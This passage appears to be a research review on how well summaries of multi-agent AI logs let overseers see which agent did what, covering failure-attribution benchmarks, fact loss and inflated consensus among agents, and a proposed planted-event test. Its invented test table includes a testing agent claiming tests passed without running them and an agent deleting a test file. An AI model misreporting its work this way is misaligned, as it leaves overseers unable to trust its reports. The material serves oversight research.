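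The most important event may also be a single unremarkable line. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that had to find the volume of a fish bag in a student paper about feeding a dragon. At step 3, an agent searched the web with an inaccurate description, and the results misled the rest of the work. A language model used to find the cause in the log of about 16,000 tokens wrongly identified a later step containing the words "Error" and "file not found". A summarizer could make a similar mistake by reporting the conspicuous error and leaving out the search.

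### Finding the agent and step behind a failure

Among the tasks researchers have measured extensively, finding the cause of a failure is the closest to attribution in summaries. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, a language model must name the responsible agent and the step at which that agent made the decisive error.

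The definition of a decisive error relies on an imagined correction. Let τ be the original run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is decisive if:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the annotations, or 27 minutes per failure. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and settled these by discussion.

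The methods Zhang and colleagues tested identified the right agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the right step in at most 14.2%. Later in 2025, Ge and colleagues found the right step in 29.35% of cases by rerunning each failed task several times and looking for recurring actions. Accuracy has since improved further. The results below are from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), which tested newer models on the same 184 failures. The short logs average 8.7 steps and the long ones 51.6.

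| Method | Model | Right agent | Right step | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one prompt | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.8% | 28.3% | 39.7% | 3.4% |
| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3% | 46.7% | 54.8% | 29.3% |

CoLFA works backward from the agents' final result, following handoffs between agents and distinctive text, such as numbers, that recurs in different steps. The model then receives detailed records of the steps found this way and a brief overview of the rest. Part of the improvement over Zhang and colleagues' results may come from the test conditions, because Luo and colleagues gave the models the correct answers to the agents' tasks, while the earlier figures average runs with and without those answers.

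Longer logs remain difficult. LongRCA contains 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps. In tests where the models did not receive the correct answers, CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash found the exact decisive step in 23.6% of cases and came within five steps in 36.2%. When the same model received the complete text of every step, it found the exact step in 19.3% of cases. More text can therefore make the decisive step harder to find, even when all of it fits in the prompt.

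None of these figures measures how often a summary is wrong. A summarizer only has to describe step 3 correctly to report that an agent searched for the wrong paper there. To call that search the decisive error, it also has to judge whether the task would have succeeded with a better search. A summary can describe every action correctly without explaining the failure, so 46% accuracy in finding the decisive step doesn't mean that 54% of statements about agents are false. A model could also blame the right agent but misreport what it did.

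### Groups of agents that lose facts

An accurate summary can still leave an overseer poorly informed if the agents themselves dropped important facts. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured this loss in discussions of 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news topics. They split the background to each question into short facts and marked those that could change someone's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. The agents then talked for three rounds, and a language model checked which facts still appeared in their messages.

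Before the discussion, the agents' messages contained nearly all the critical facts. By the third round, between 22% and 72% of those facts no longer appeared in any agent's messages, depending on the model, the subject and who could talk to whom. In news discussions where every agent could read all the others' messages, GPT-4.1 agents kept 32% of the critical facts, Gemini 3 agents 65% and Qwen 3.5 agents 72%.

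To see how many facts disappear simply because agents write several messages in a row, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 agents write for three rounds without seeing one another's messages. On the news topics, these agents lost 19% of the critical facts, compared with 68% when they could interact, so most of the loss came from the interaction.

The agents' positions also moved closer together. Telling them to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but made little difference to the facts. An overseer therefore can't assume that a lively argument between agents covers the evidence well.

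A fact counts as lost here if no agent repeats it in the latest round, even though it is still in the log. A summary based on the agents' final messages will miss the fact, but a summary of the whole discussion can report that one agent raised it in the first round and no agent returned to it.

### Do agents agree more than people?

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* compared groups of agents with 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The researcher replaced each participant with an agent that started from that person's answer. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons before answering.

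Human groups reached full agreement 24% of the time if silent members are assumed to have kept their last recorded answer, and 57% of the time if only members who posted a message are counted. The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which everyone posted. All members ended with the same answer in 51.1% of these human groups, compared with 85.2% of the matching groups of chat agents and 95.6% of the groups of reasoning agents.

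Agreement did not mean the agents were right. When the researcher replaced the familiar cards with neutral words, the reasoning agents still agreed in 98.7% of groups, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

The agents could also agree without discussion. With the original cards, 91% of groups of reasoning agents gave identical answers when they couldn't see one another's messages, and all of them did when they could. For chat agents, making messages visible raised the rate from 31% to 87%. "All the agents gave the same answer" would be a faithful summary of a unanimous group, but "the agents persuaded one another" would often be unsupported.

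### Comparing a summary with the discussion

A tester checking for invented consensus must therefore compare the summary with what the agents said, not with the views they were given at the start. Suppose three agents are deciding whether to release some software. A and B start in favor, and C starts against it because a security test has failed. In the second round, C writes, "I withdraw my objection." In the third, all three vote to release, and nobody mentions the test.

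"All three agents supported the release" is a faithful summary of the outcome, but it would look like an invented consensus if checked against the agents' starting views. It would be false if C had simply stopped talking about the test and never voted. A stance table can distinguish these cases if it also records each agent's starting position.

The summary should still mention the failed test, which an overseer would want to know about. A tester can find out where such facts are lost by counting them in the agents' final messages and again in the summary. Suppose the discussion contains ten critical facts, the agents' final messages keep four of them, and the summary includes only three of those four. The summary then covers 75% of the critical facts in the final messages but only 30% of those in the discussion. The agents dropped six facts, and the summarizer failed to recover those six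 and lost one more. Better summarization could restore all seven, but the agents would still have made their decision without considering six of them.

### Summaries checked against the full log

Few studies have directly tested summaries of agent transcripts against the full log. Several others use such summaries for different purposes. *CompactionRL* (2026) has a language model rate the faithfulness of handoff summaries while training agents. *AMA-Bench* (2026) tests memory by compressing agent logs and asking detailed questions about what happened. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses summaries of past runs to help estimate benchmark scores.

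The closest direct test comes from Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*. They collected 548 logs of single agents answering questions with the help of tools such as web search. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then wrote explanations of what the agents had done, either directly from the log or by a longer method:

1. The model splits the user's question into separate requirements.
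2. For each step of the log, it records whether the agent acted as if a requirement was met and which lines provide evidence for it. Evidence from the agent's own statements stays separate from evidence returned by tools.
3. A program discards any entry that doesn't point to a suitable line.
4. The model writes the explanation from the remaining entries.

This record can show when an agent treats a claim as settled without evidence. A summary based on the agent's own account would probably repeat that claim as fact.

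Human evaluators reviewed explanations of 32 logs. They judged 46% of the 26 explanations that Gemini wrote directly from the log to be unfaithful to it, and all 32 explanations from the longer method to be at least partly faithful. Despite their errors, the direct explanations were often fluent and seemed reasonably complete.

The 46% comes from a small sample and a lightweight model, and stronger models may do much better. It could also understate the problem for long logs, because the faithfulness ratings excluded logs for which direct prompting failed to produce an explanation. This happened with 18% of all 548 logs, despite up to 20 attempts, partly because some logs exceeded the 250,000-token limit of the researchers' free plan.

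Vineis and colleagues broke down one result by log length, the accuracy of the step-by-step records. For one type of agent, records from the longer method matched 90% of a human annotator's entries in logs of up to 10 steps, 86% in logs of 11 to 30 steps and 94% in longer logs. When Gemini filled in the same form in a single attempt, the figures were 12%, 8% and 0%. Each group contained only three to five logs, and a single mistake made a whole entry wrong, so these are not error rates for ordinary summaries. But the results suggest that going through a log step by step helps more as the log gets longer.

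The study also tested a language-model judge, Muse-Spark-1.2-Contributor, which compared each explanation with the record from the longer method rather than with the log. The judge flagged 14 of the 16 explanations that people had called unfaithful. The published rates imply that it also flagged about 20 of the 70 that people had accepted, so only about four in ten flags were correct. Some of the incorrect flags may have occurred because an explanation mentioned something that was in the log but missing from the record. The judge was much worse at detecting omissions, and flagged only 9 of the 25 explanations that people found incomplete.

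Each log came from a single agent, so the study couldn't measure whether summaries credit actions to the right agent.

### A test with planted events

A tester could place known events in the logs of several agents and check whether summaries report them correctly. Each event should be something any overseer would need to know, so that leaving it out is clearly an error. The examples below are invented.

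| Event in the log | Faithful summary | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| The coding agent deletes a test file | The coding agent deleted a test file | The testing agent deleted a test file |
| The testing agent says that all tests passed, but never ran them | The testing agent reported that all tests passed, but the log contains no test run | All tests passed |
| The research agent finds a price, and the planning agent repeats it | The research agent found the price | The planning agent found the price |
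| The review agent objects to a release and later withdraws the objection | The review agent objected but later withdrew | The review agent opposed the release |

The procedure would be:

1. Have one agent carry out the planned action during a real run, so that the other agents react to it naturally. Pasting a line into a finished log could leave later messages that contradict it.
2. Make versions of each log in several lengths by adding or removing unrelated work around the event. Vary whether the event comes early, in the middle or late.
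3. Ask several models to summarize what each agent did, without hinting at the event. Include logs in which the event never happened, to see whether the models invent it.
4. Have people who know the planted events mark each one as reported with the right agent, reported with the wrong agent, reported without an agent, or missing. They should also note whether the summary describes the event itself correctly.

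Suppose the test includes 100 events at each length and gives these invented results:

| Log length | Right agent | Wrong agent | No agent named | Missing | Wrong agent, as a share of events with an agent named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tokens | 90 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2% |
| 100,000 tokens | 76 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 5% |
| 400,000 tokens | 45 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 10% |

The number of events with the wrong agent rises only from two to five, but the summaries of the longest logs name an agent for just 50 events, so one in ten of those names is wrong. A single accuracy score would combine these errors with the 40 missing events, although the two problems need different remedies. A program can catch many of the wrong names by comparing them with the log's labels, but this check doesn't catch missing events.

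One hundred events for each length would be enough to reveal large differences but not to confirm a very low error rate. If all 100 events appeared with the right agent, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The events should come from many separate logs, since a model that confuses two agents may do so throughout a log.

Planted events may also be more conspicuous than natural ones. Who&When and LongRCA could provide a comparison, because people have already labeled the decisive step in each of their 1,324 failures. A tester could ask for an ordinary summary of each log and check whether it describes that step and names the right agent, even if it doesn't identify the step as the cause. In the dragon example, the summary would only need to report which agent made the search at step 3 and what it searched for.
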